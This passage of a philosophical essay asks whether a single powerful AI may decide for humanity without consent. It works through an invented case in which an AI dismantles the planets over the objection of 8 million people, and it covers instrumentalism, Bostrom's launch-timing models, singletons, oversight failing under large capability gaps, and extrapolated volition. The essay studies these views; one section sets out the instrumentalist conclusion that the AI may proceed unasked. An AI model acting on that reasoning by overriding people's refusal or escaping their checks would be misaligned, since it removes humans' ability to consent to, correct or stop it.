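# May a single powerful AI decide for people it has not asked? Legitimacy, consent and the people affected

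## The question and the terms it needs

Political legitimacy is the right to decide for other people. It is distinct from the power to do so and from the quality of the decisions. Philosophers have mostly asked what could give a state that right. A smaller and newer literature addresses the same question for artificial intelligence (AI), assuming that one AI system, or a few people using it, might become able to decide what happens to the Earth and the Solar System without asking anyone who lives there.

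The conversion case is an invented example that makes the question concrete. An AI can take the planets apart and build computers out of the material. On those computers it would run excellent simulated lives, which would be long, healthy, varied and open to everybody now alive. Nearly all of the 8 billion people would gain, by their own standards as well as the AI's. One in a thousand, or 8 million people, object because they want the physical world left as it is so that they can go on studying it. The AI needs nobody's help and nobody can stop it. The example assumes at first that the AI's forecasts are correct and its offer is honest.

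### Ignored, counted, heard, or able to refuse

The AI could ignore the 8 million when it plans. It could count their interests, weighing their loss against everyone else's gain. It could hear them, letting them make their case and giving them some influence over the outcome. Or it could let them refuse, and do nothing to them without their permission.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Say that each of the other 7.992 billion people gains the same amount, *g*, and that each objector loses an amount *L*. An AI that weighs everyone equally and adds up will go ahead whenever 7,992 million × *g* is greater than 8 million × *L*, which is to say whenever *L* is less than 999 × *g*. The objectors' interests count in full, and they lose the physical world anyway, unless each of them stands to lose about a thousand times what each other person stands to gain. (A rule that gives extra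 weight to heavy losses would move that threshold.)

Hearing them may not help much either, if it only means giving them a vote. They hold 0.1 per cent of the votes and would have to win over nearly 4 billion other people for a majority. They might do better by talking. Perhaps they would be content with the Earth and a few moons, an option the AI had not included in its calculation.

Once people can refuse, the outcome depends on what their refusal covers, not on how many of them refuse. If it covers only the objector's own body and home, the AI can convert everything else and leave 8 million people in their homes with nothing outside to study. If it covers the planets, a single objector can stop the other 7,999,999,999 people.

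Someone defending the AI's decision could claim that it represented the 8 million in any of these cases except the one where it ignored them. The claim would be true if the AI had an accurate model of what they wanted and gave their wishes weight, if delegates had argued and voted for them, or if an agent had held their power of refusal and been free to use it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) imagine a nearly perfect version of the accurate model. Their superintelligence, an AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities, learns people's preferences, anticipates how they will shift, and builds them into its decisions without continual input from anyone. It would take people's preferences into account without giving them a say. Bostrom and his colleagues give three grounds for political participation: it brings in information, it helps the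 result reflect many interests, and it may be good in itself. The superintelligence could make the information redundant and might reflect people's interests better than voting does. They leave open whether participation would still be good in itself, and they allow that people might come to find it perverse to take part once their interventions only made things worse.

### Standing, say, consent and legitimacy

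A decision affects a person when it helps or harms her interests, whether or not she took part in it. She has standing when the decider must count her interests. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would still share the risk of creating a superintelligence. They argue that norms of fairness require that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. This gives her a strong form of standing without requiring anyone to ask her anything.

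Having a say in a decision means having actual influence on it. People can have a say and still not get the outcome they wanted, as voters on the losing side of an election do.

Consent is a person's own permission, and a refusal is binding as far as that person is concerned. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke made consent the test of political power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that he accepted tacit consent, so people could bind themselves without expressly agreeing. He also held that an authority that suspends natural law is illegitimate whatever people have agreed to. The narrower sense, which excludes tacit consent, is the useful one for the conversion case, because an AI that had asked nobody could otherwise treat the silence of 8 billion people as permission. Consent in this sense also differs from hypothetical consent,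 which is what people would agree to under stated conditions whether or not anyone asked them.

Even explicit consent can count for little if a very persuasive AI obtained it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system able to talk almost any unaided person into almost any position or deal. If such a system existed, they say, it would be wrong to keep treating consent as nearly enough to make a transaction acceptable, and people might need a qualified AI adviser of their own before their agreement counted.

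Legitimacy is the right to make a decision for others, and a person can have that right and decide badly, or decide well without it. Suppose a neighbour with a key to your flat sells your old car while you are on holiday, gets twice what you would have got, and leaves you the money. It was a good sale, but she had no right to make it. Had she left the car alone, you would have driven it until it was worth nothing, which would have been a foolish decision but yours to make. Similarly, a properly elected council has the right to decide where to build a bridge, even if it chooses the wrong place. One contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* (2013), a debate on a philosophy blog about a book that denies the authority of all states, argued that a right to rule, like many rights, includes "a right to do wrong", so a state can keep the right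 while some of its acts are unjustified. The contributor thought it an open question how many such acts, or how bad, would forfeit it.

Philosophers disagree about how far the separation goes. The sociologist Max Weber counted a regime as legitimate if people believed they should accept its authority. An AI that could shape beliefs could easily be legitimate in this sense, which is a reason to ask instead whether people really should accept its authority. John Rawls thought that unjust political institutions could be legitimate, but that just ones always were. Philip Pettit agrees that legitimate institutions can be unjust, but he thinks a state can also be illegitimate because it imposed a perfectly just order in the wrong way. Thomas Hobbes left almost no gap between legitimacy and effective power. He thought that a promise to obey a threatening conqueror created as good a sovereign as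 any other covenant, so long as the sovereign then protected its subjects. On Pettit's view, the conversion could be a wonderful outcome that the AI had no business bringing about. Hobbes would have found that objection hard to make sense of, at least while the AI kept everyone safe.

It also matters what the right contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of political authority separates being justified in issuing and enforcing directives from having the power to impose duties on other people. If the AI were only justified, it would do no wrong by converting the planets, but the 8 million might also do no wrong by getting in its way. If it had the power to impose duties, it could give them a duty to stand aside.

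### An AI that nobody can stop

The conversion case differs from a quarrel over a new dam in that the AI can act alone. An optimiser, in the technical sense, is a system that searches among possible actions for those that bring it nearest to a target. A powerful optimiser is an AI that can reshape the world towards a goal, with nobody able to stop it. An optimiser need not be malicious or conscious, and its target may be admirable.

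The more general idea is called a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a friendly superintelligent machine if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Calling a world order a singleton therefore doesn't determine whether it is legitimate, since its inhabitants might elect the people who run it. Bostrom also sees advantages in a singleton, which could end arms races and prevent a scramble for space that burned up the resources at stake.

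Votes, courts, emigration and revolt restrain ordinary rulers because rulers need things from the people they rule. An election removes a president only because clerks, police and soldiers act on the result, and a court's ruling binds a ministry only because other officials carry it out. Emigrants take their labour and taxes with them. Revolts tend to succeed when the army stops fighting. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime last without the support of wider elites or the public, and an AI that ran its own machines would depend on people even less. In the conversion case, people could not emigrate because no unconverted planet would be left. Bostrom also points out that a badly run state may lose its people, fall behind its competitors, suffer invasion, or learn from happier neighbours, but none of this can happen to a bad singleton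 because it has no neighbours. He thinks such an order might be permanently stable if technologies of surveillance and mind control developed far enough.

An AI's power can come from superior ability as well as force. Legislators can supervise a central bank because they can roughly follow what it is doing, judge its results, and take its mandate away. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government tacitly assume this rough parity of mind between rulers and ruled. The paper tests a hypothetical superintelligence with a limited mandate against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether people can correct it or shut it down), non-domination (freedom from anyone's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used), keeping decisions at the lowest workable level, and resilience under stress. Four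 of the six show structural failures, and Rost thinks better institutional design could repair two of those. In ordinary government, checks on power are fairly independent, so a court may catch what a parliament missed. Rost's more troubling finding is that under a very large gap in ability the checks weaken together, because each needs somebody who can see what the ruler is doing. The argument is conceptual and takes the gap as given, so a more modest gap would leave more of the checks working.

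None of this shows that a powerful optimiser would defy a vote, since its makers might have built it to obey. But its obedience would then come from its goal, so voters would keep their check on it only while that goal stayed the same.

### One AI, or a few people behind it

A powerful optimiser might pursue a goal of its own or carry out the instructions of a small group, and the difference matters enormously to the group. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two cases together when they discuss the advantage that the first superintelligent AI, "or the entity controlling that AI", might gain. That seems right for people on the outside, since the same machines could take apart their planet in either case. Outsiders also couldn't easily find out which arrangement they were living under. An AI could speak through human officials who sincerely believed they were in charge, and a small group could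 find it convenient to say that the AI had decided.

A clique of people still differs from a machine with a fixed goal. Its members quarrel, grow old and feel shame, and others may be able to hold them responsible later if they lose power. Outsiders therefore have a little more to hope for from the clique, though less if a machine is guarding it. But a person who asks what right anyone had to decide without her is owed an equally good answer in both cases.

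### How near this is

No such AI exists in late 2026, but AI is speeding up the development of better AI. The most direct outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's Claude models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and found human researchers still in control of the process. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI researchers better than any human team to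 arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Naam counters in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter real-world tasks than such forecasts imply.

### Five answers

People in the industry have begun to argue about where AI is heading as well as how soon it will get there. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *AI #197*, but adds that strong forces would push towards a handover once a superintelligence existed, and that every known alternative looks even worse in some way.

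Philosophers offer at least five answers to the conversion case. The first is that good results are enough, so the AI may go ahead if it has counted everyone's interests correctly and conversion comes out best. The second is that hypothetical agreement is enough, so the AI needs no vote if everyone would accept its plan under suitable conditions, for instance if they knew more and reasoned better (their extrapolated volition). The third is that the people affected must have a real say. Some writers base this on the all-affected principle, the rule that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The fourth is stricter and gives each person a veto over risk to themselves, so a single objector could hold up the whole project. The fifth gives each person a share of the Solar System and whatever lies beyond it, to run as they like, instead of making one decision for everybody.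 The 8 million could then pool their shares and leave some of it unconverted.

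## The view that good results are enough

The first of the five answers is that an AI may decide for everybody if it decides better than anyone else would. Philosophers call this position instrumentalism, because its defenders treat political power as an instrument and judge it only by how well it works. They think nobody has a right to rule, or to a share in ruling, unless granting that right leads to good results.

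### Whoever decides best may decide

The philosopher Richard Arneson has defended instrumentalism since the 1990s. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he holds that a society ought to have whichever system of government would bring about the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. He applies this test mostly to democracy, which he supports with qualifications. *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) argues that democracy, when it is legitimate, is legitimate because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. On his view, a citizen's claim to a vote is better founded than a duke's claim to a seat in parliament only because giving citizens votes has better results.

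A system passes the test if no available alternative would produce better results, even if its own results are miserable. Improving on today's governments would therefore not be enough for an AI to pass. It would also have to do better than, say, the same AI advising elected governments.

An instrumentalist cannot ignore anyone, because the principles for judging results must be impartial. An AI that ignored the 8 million objectors would break this rule, as would one that ignored the other 7.992 billion people. Arneson leaves open what the standard for judging results should be. It could be well-being, human rights, a fair distribution of resources, or how far people live together as equals. So an instrumentalist can give heavy losses extra weight instead of simply adding up gains and losses. But the view does not require the AI to ask the objectors anything.

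Arneson gives a good example of why asking the 8 million may not help them. He pictures mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland with a permanent Protestant majority that passes laws subordinating Catholics, while every Catholic remains free to vote, organise and speak. He also imagines a leader without rivals who uses that power to keep everyone else on equal terms. A Catholic might reasonably prefer the leader. The 8 million would also be a permanent minority, and a much smaller one, so they have some reason to prefer a fair-minded AI to a vote they are bound to lose.

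The weakness is that an instrumentalist's support for democracy depends on facts about human rulers, who need votes and don't know everything voters know. A powerful AI might have neither limitation, so someone who supports democracy on Arneson's grounds could abandon it without changing their principles. The people governed by the AI might also be unable to check whether the results were as good as claimed, which is Rost's worry about very large gaps in ability.

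### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, called his account of authority the service conception. Before any authority gives an order, people already have reasons to avoid poisoning themselves, help pay for the hospital they use and avoid hitting other cars. In his view, an authority is justified when people act on those reasons better by following it than by working things out for themselves. A patient who takes the dose her pharmacist tells her to take does better than one who guesses, though she never elected the pharmacist. Raz justified democracy in the same way, by its ability to deliver sound decisions.

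Raz's test applies person by person and subject by subject. The pharmacist has no such authority over a colleague who knows as much about drugs, or over anybody's choice of career. Raz added that authority is legitimate only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself, and marriage is an obvious case where it doesn't. An AI might therefore have authority over medicine and air traffic but not over whether a person should give up the physical world.

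Raz's test is therefore harder for the conversion to meet than Arneson's. An AI could meet Arneson's with a plan that left some people worse off, provided the results were best overall. To have Raz's kind of authority over the 8 million, it would have to help them act on reasons they already have. They may well have some reasons to give way. If the conversion would do enormous good for everyone else, that is a moral reason for them not to obstruct it, and the AI might judge the strength of that reason better than they do. But they also have a reason to go on studying rocks and stars, and an order to stop doesn't help them act on it.

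### Forty years against 1,400

The fullest attempt to work out what good results would require of AI concerns the date at which to launch a superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive and sets future generations aside. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, so that doing without superintelligence is not a safe choice. Launching it, he argues, is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. (Surgeons normally get the patient's agreement first, which is a problem for the analogy, but the sums can be done without it.)

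His simplest model offers two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence the average living person has about 40 years left, taking a worldwide life expectancy of roughly 73 and a median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everybody at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

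(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

The general version uses yearly death rates. Call the rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be weights for how good a year of life is before and after. Someone who faces a constant death rate *m* can expect 1/*m* more years, which are worth *q*/*m* after weighting. So launching pays if (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀, or

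*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent in the 1,400-year case, and from 33 to 67 per cent in the 60-year case.

Bostrom denies that this makes a 97 per cent risk acceptable. In a reply to a reader's comment on the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, given the assumptions, and that calling such a risk acceptable could be highly misleading. The paper's list of limits, however, has the heading "Acceptable AI-risk".

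### The more cautious models

In the later models, people can wait while researchers lower the risk of catastrophe, but deaths continue at the old rate in the meantime. If the risk shrinks at a continuous yearly rate *r*, Bostrom's assumptions imply that it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). For a risk that shrinks by 10 per cent a year, this is about 19 per cent. A project that began with a 50 per cent risk would wait 9.4 years and then launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

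Bostrom next allows for people who care less about years in the distant future. This matters a great deal because nearly all of the 1,400 years are in the distant future. Adding a discount rate of 3 per cent to both death rates in the formula lowers the limit for launching now rather than never from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. He also allows for each extra year being worth less than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot.

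The table shows how long it is best to wait in Bostrom's models if the risk shrinks by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except the top row's equal weighting of years.

| Assumption | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% a year less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
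| Life after launch is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year adds less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even on the last row, a project that starts at 50 per cent launches at a risk of 20.6 per cent.

In the most detailed models, safety improves fastest just after a system capable of general intelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. The best plan is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If developers can also test the system as they go, they should commit to a rule for responding to the results rather than to a fixed date. Bostrom adds that these findings alone don't imply any particular policy, since nobody controls the timing and a badly managed pause could make things worse.

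The reason to hurry is largely the number of people who would die during the wait. If medicine lowered death rates without superintelligence, the best wait would be longer. In one of his scenarios, with a 50 per cent starting risk, the best wait grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary mortality falls to the post-launch level as soon as the system exists, and to 14.9 with a lower discount rate.

### Who gains and who loses

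An average can rise while many people's prospects get worse. Suppose a launch has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds 20 years to each person's life. The average person, with 40 years left, would then have 0.7 × 60, or 42, expected years, a gain of two. An old man with 10 years left would have 0.7 × 30, or 21, a gain of 11. A child with 70 years left would have 0.7 × 90, or 63, a loss of seven.

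Bostrom accepts that interests conflict in this way, and that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should in general want an earlier launch than comfortable people. He thinks giving extra weight to the worse off, as many theories of justice do, would probably shorten the wait. This depends on the worse off getting the medicine. One commenter suspected that billionaires would get it first and perhaps keep it for themselves. The model leaves out this possibility because it gives everyone the same long life.

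Another commenter questioned a footnote in which Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. Launching would then raise average life expectancy even if it were certain to kill nearly 97% of people, as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. The commenter expected most people to find that horrifying, and argued that the original gamble is if anything worse, because it may leave no survivors to have descendants.

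Bostrom replied that killing a random part of humanity might differ morally from letting technology proceed, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. An instrumentalist can easily use the point about unequal outcomes, because equality can count as a good result. The point about killing is harder to use, because it gives weight to how a result comes about, and someone who holds that results are enough can't easily do that.

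### Wishes that life-years do not capture

The model counts quality-adjusted years of life, but people want other things too. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit mentioned that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. He complained that Bostrom's analysis hands the decision about surgery to a utilitarian planner and leaves out the patient's preferences.

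The 8 million objectors show how much this can hide. Suppose that conversion carries no risk and gives each of them 1,400 years of simulated life in place of 40 years in the physical world. By the formula, they gain unless a simulated year is worth less than a thirty-fifth of a physical one. An astronomer who valued a year in the simulation at a tenth of a year at her telescope would count as a large winner. She might agree that the weights were right and still refuse, because she wants the planets to go on existing.

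Bostrom answered that he had not offered the analysis as the correct moral view, or as what he would endorse all things considered. He treats it as one element to examine separately, or as one party in a "moral parliament" that represents rival ethical theories. On the surgery, he agreed that the patient presumably makes the final decision and said that an analysis of the trade-offs can still inform the choice. He also thought AI could do a lot to help people understand the world by explaining things better.

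The mathematician Olle Häggström, who names Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, objects to this sort of defence in *Full speed ahead!* He says that Bostrom counts only people alive today and replaces their preferences with their well-being. Häggström guesses that the average person would reject a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life, let alone a risk of 20 or 95 per cent. He regards the reply that such people are confused about their own good as a kind of paternalism, which he does not favour here. He also finds "not a word about consent" in Bostrom's paper, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched such an AI. He calls the paper's stated limits a deniability clause, and fears that politicians will take its numbers literally.

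He is only guessing about the average person, but the model's results do change a lot once people care about more than their own years. One reader rebuilt the basic model and asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that shrinks by 10 per cent a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, while life expectancy fell only from 1,120 years to 1,008. Others in the discussion doubted that people care so much about distant generations. One cited falling birth rates and a survey in which Schubert and colleagues found that people, when asked plainly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

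These criticisms weaken the model more than they weaken instrumentalism. Arneson's standard can include wishes of any kind, and an AI could give the astronomer's wish whatever weight it deserves. To do so, the AI would have to find out what she wishes and how strongly, which usually means asking her.

### Why someone who cares only for results should still consult

Suppose that five groups can each launch a superintelligence, and that launching now would do more harm than good. Each group studies the question honestly and has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should go ahead. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one launches is about 41 per cent. With twenty groups it would be 88 per cent. Even if no group is selfish or reckless, a launch happens if just one of them is too optimistic.

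Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Their example is a group of scientists who have accidentally made a strain of HIV that spreads through the air, and who must each decide whether to publish. They recommend that people in such a position share what they know and defer to the group's judgement, even if each of them cares only about the common good.

If the five groups agreed to launch only when at least three of them were in favour, the chance of a harmful launch would fall from 41 per cent to just under 1 per cent. Requiring unanimity would reduce it further, but it would also block good launches. If each group had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a good launch, at least one would block it 41 per cent of the time. So the argument supports consultation and something like majority voting, but gives much weaker support for a veto. It also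 assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that read the same papers and train similar systems would tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

Even an AI with no rivals could face a version of the curse over time. If it reconsidered an irreversible and harmful step every year, with an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging it each time, it would have a 41 per cent chance of taking the step within five years.

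Consultation can also bring in knowledge that no single decider has. The political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson defend democracy largely on this ground, as a set of institutions in which diverse ideas compete and people keep testing them. *Democratic legitimacy and democracy's priority* (2013), a Crooked Timber blog essay on their work, points out that democracy then has a claim to legitimacy only as long as its ways of pooling knowledge are effective, and asks how to assess that. The test is empty if whatever a democracy decides counts as effective, but democracy might fail it if there is a separate standard.

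Anyone who claims that an AI decides best has to answer the same question about the AI. Consulting people can correct the AI's forecasts, but if people disagree about whether a wonderful simulated life is better than a shorter one among real planets, consulting them can't settle the disagreement. An instrumentalist must take a position on it before she can say who decides best.

### The verdict on the conversion case

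An instrumentalist will allow the conversion if it beats every feasible alternative, and one alternative is to convert everything except the Earth, which contains about one part in 450 of the mass of the planets. If each other person's gain, *g*, is proportional to the material available, sparing the Earth reduces that gain by *g*/450, or about 17.8 million × *g* in total. That is a little over 2*g* for each of the 8 million objectors. An AI that adds up gains and losses should therefore spare the Earth if keeping it is worth more than that to each objector, as it may be to many of them. Stopping the whole conversion would require a loss of 999 × *g* to each objector.

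The AI also has less reason to consult anyone than the five groups had, because the example assumes that its forecasts are correct. If the forecasts were in doubt, it ought to wait, ask, and convert the planets a little at a time, since it couldn't put them back. But if it has learned what the 8 million want, given their wishes full weight, compared every plan, and still found that complete conversion is best, then on this view it may go ahead without asking them, and doing so does them no wrong.

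## The view that what people would agree to is enough

Someone who thinks power over people must rest on their agreement will want more than good results, but she may not want a vote. Hypothetical consent, the second of the five answers, may be enough for her, since it requires only that people would agree if asked. This standard suits a powerful AI because an AI that can predict people's answers doesn't need to collect them.

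### A contract that nobody made

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own wealth, talents, religion or aims. In the conversion case, a person behind the veil wouldn't know whether she was an astronomer who wants Jupiter left alone or one of the 7.992 billion others. If she treated herself as equally likely to be anyone, she would weigh 0.999 × *g* against 0.001 × *L* and reach the same threshold as an AI that adds up gains and losses. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a fair choice of this kind leads to adding up gains and losses. Rawls thought people wouldn't gamble with something so important. His choosers don't know the odds, and they secure basic liberties for everyone before they trade off anything else. For a follower of Rawls, then, the answer depends largely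 on whether studying the physical world is part of a basic liberty, such as freedom of thought, or only a preference.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), did not use the veil. He held that an act is wrong if people looking for principles they could all live with could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. He compares objections one person at a time and doesn't add up many people's small ones. Sparing the Earth costs each other person about *g*/450, so on Scanlon's account an astronomer has a strong case if her own loss is greater than that, even if she is the only objector. For an AI that adds up losses, hers would have to be a little over 2*g*. For Scanlon, she can complain of losing her life's work, but the mere belief that planets ought to go on existing gives her no ground for rejecting a principle, because it doesn't concern what the principle does to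 anybody.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the standard objection in a 1973 essay on Rawls. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, and on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. The objection doesn't depend on the owner's ignorance. A neighbour who sells your car without asking has no right to do so, even if you would have agreed to the price.

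Contractualists reply that they never meant the agreement to bind anyone as a promise does. Rawls thought an imaginary choice matters because we already accept its conditions as fair, so working it through shows us what our own beliefs commit us to. Scanlon's test is likewise a way of finding out whether one could justify an act to each person it affects. Dworkin could accept most of this, since he thought an imaginary contract might draw attention to a good argument. But if the argument is what justifies the plan, an AI whose plan everyone would accept has good evidence that the plan is fair and still has nobody's permission. Surgeons operate on an unconscious patient because she would presumably agree, but they ask a patient who is awake, and the 8 million can be asked too.

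### What people would want if they knew more

A programmer who wanted an AI to act on hypothetical agreement would have to specify the conditions for that agreement. The best-known attempt is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). It begins with a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his volition, box B, which he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence should work out the volition of humanity as a whole and act on the parts where people's volitions agree.

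Knowing more is the first of four idealising conditions. The second is thinking faster, so the AI also has to work out what people would want with more thought, since an extra week of it often turns up a simpler way to get the same thing. The third is being more the people they wish they were. For example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The fourth is having "grown up farther together", so the AI should model people arguing with and influencing one another instead of reasoning alone. People's own wishes also decide which of their desires to count and how to interpret the result.

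Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopaedia article, reduces the conditions to three: knowing everything the AI knows, being able to consider all the arguments at its speed, and having perfect self-knowledge with better self-control. It omits the earlier condition of growing up together.

Yudkowsky would not let people decide for each other based on what they would agree to. He thinks a friend's disagreement is final once the friend has heard the argument, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too keen to interfere for others' good. He exempts the AI, saying that "different precautions apply" to it. Much of the case for his proposal depends on this exemption, and so on how well an AI can predict people, which experiments can partly test.

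### Where wishes diverge

The AI is supposed to act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. Yudkowsky names three things that weaken its authority to act: spread, when the AI can't predict what a person would want; muddle, when her wishes contradict each other; and distance, when her extrapolated wish would be hard to explain to her now. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a minor, muddled preference in 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one in 10 per cent.

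He also wanted objections to count for more than proposals. An 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

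In the Arbital article's example, nearly everyone would want an AI to stop another machine from turning them into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. If a method for finding agreement found none even about the paperclips, its designers should suspect the method.

Yudkowsky expected a fair amount of agreement, for two reasons. Many disputes rest on mistakes of fact or hasty thinking, which the first two conditions would remove. Mutual hatreds would also cancel out, while goodwill towards everybody would add up. But hatreds cancel best when the hostile groups are about the same size, and very little cancels when a large majority dislikes a small minority.

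Within two days of writing the proposal, Yudkowsky revised it. He had described a world to live in, but now saw the proposal only as a first step, a way of asking humanity what should come next. That might be a constitution, a different AI, or no AI. He also demoted his rules about the balance of yes and no, which the 8 million would rely on, because they could make a bad first design too hard to replace. The rules might appear at the start, but only if they didn't cause this problem.

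### Whose wishes go in

Yudkowsky's proposal counts all living people equally and gives the programmers no extra share. To argue for this, he imagines members of al-Qaeda who are building a superintelligence and are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He asks what he would advise them to do if he had to follow the same advice himself. He can't tell them to extrapolate only the wishes of people like him, since they would tell him the same thing about people like them. Each side would therefore tell the other to include everybody. He also hopes that including everybody will remove a motive to fight over who builds the AI.

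Very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI and Bostrom's little girl in Azerbaijan are also included. The reasoning on Arbital is that they will live in the future at stake, and that ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead. Animals and the dead get no votes at the start, though the extrapolated living could decide to protect or include them. "Everyone now alive" is meant to be a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on because it stands out.

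A critic in the comments on the article doubts that giving equal weight to everyone now alive stands out enough from the alternatives. Others could just as naturally propose weighting people by their present influence, or including all the humans who have ever lived. Equal weights would also reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to start the fight that the proposal is meant to prevent.

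Yudkowsky considered giving each person their own wish instead. He rejected this as a starting point because a collective process could later decide to let individuals go their own way, but separate individual processes could never rewrite the rules that govern them all. He agreed with a questioner who worried that extrapolated majorities could coerce individuals. If 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish at heart, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, which he called "a real possibility". He refused to write in a list of rights to prevent this, because he thought that would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong.

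His safeguard was an off switch. Before the AI takes permanent action, one person, the Last Judge, might look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but not change it. Even this worried him, because a visitor from 1800 would find much of the year 2000 horrifying, including some of its moral progress, and might well have pressed the switch.

Arbital describes a more elaborate check for the case where 90 per cent of extrapolated humanity would happily own artificial people as slaves. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, then checks whether the people who contributed to the project would, by their own extrapolated wishes, approve the result as a whole. If they would reject it, the AI tries again without the people who would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This is a sensible precaution against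 disaster, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. An astronomer who had no part in the project, for example, couldn't use it to save the planets.

Yudkowsky claims less for the proposal than a defender of its legitimacy would need. He calls it his attempt "not to be a jerk" and describes its likely output as emergency first aid for civilisation until people can vote for themselves. He also says it would have no moral authority and nobody would be obliged to agree with it. On that description, an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes would be acting considerately, but people would still be entitled to object.

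### Would one person's wishes do?

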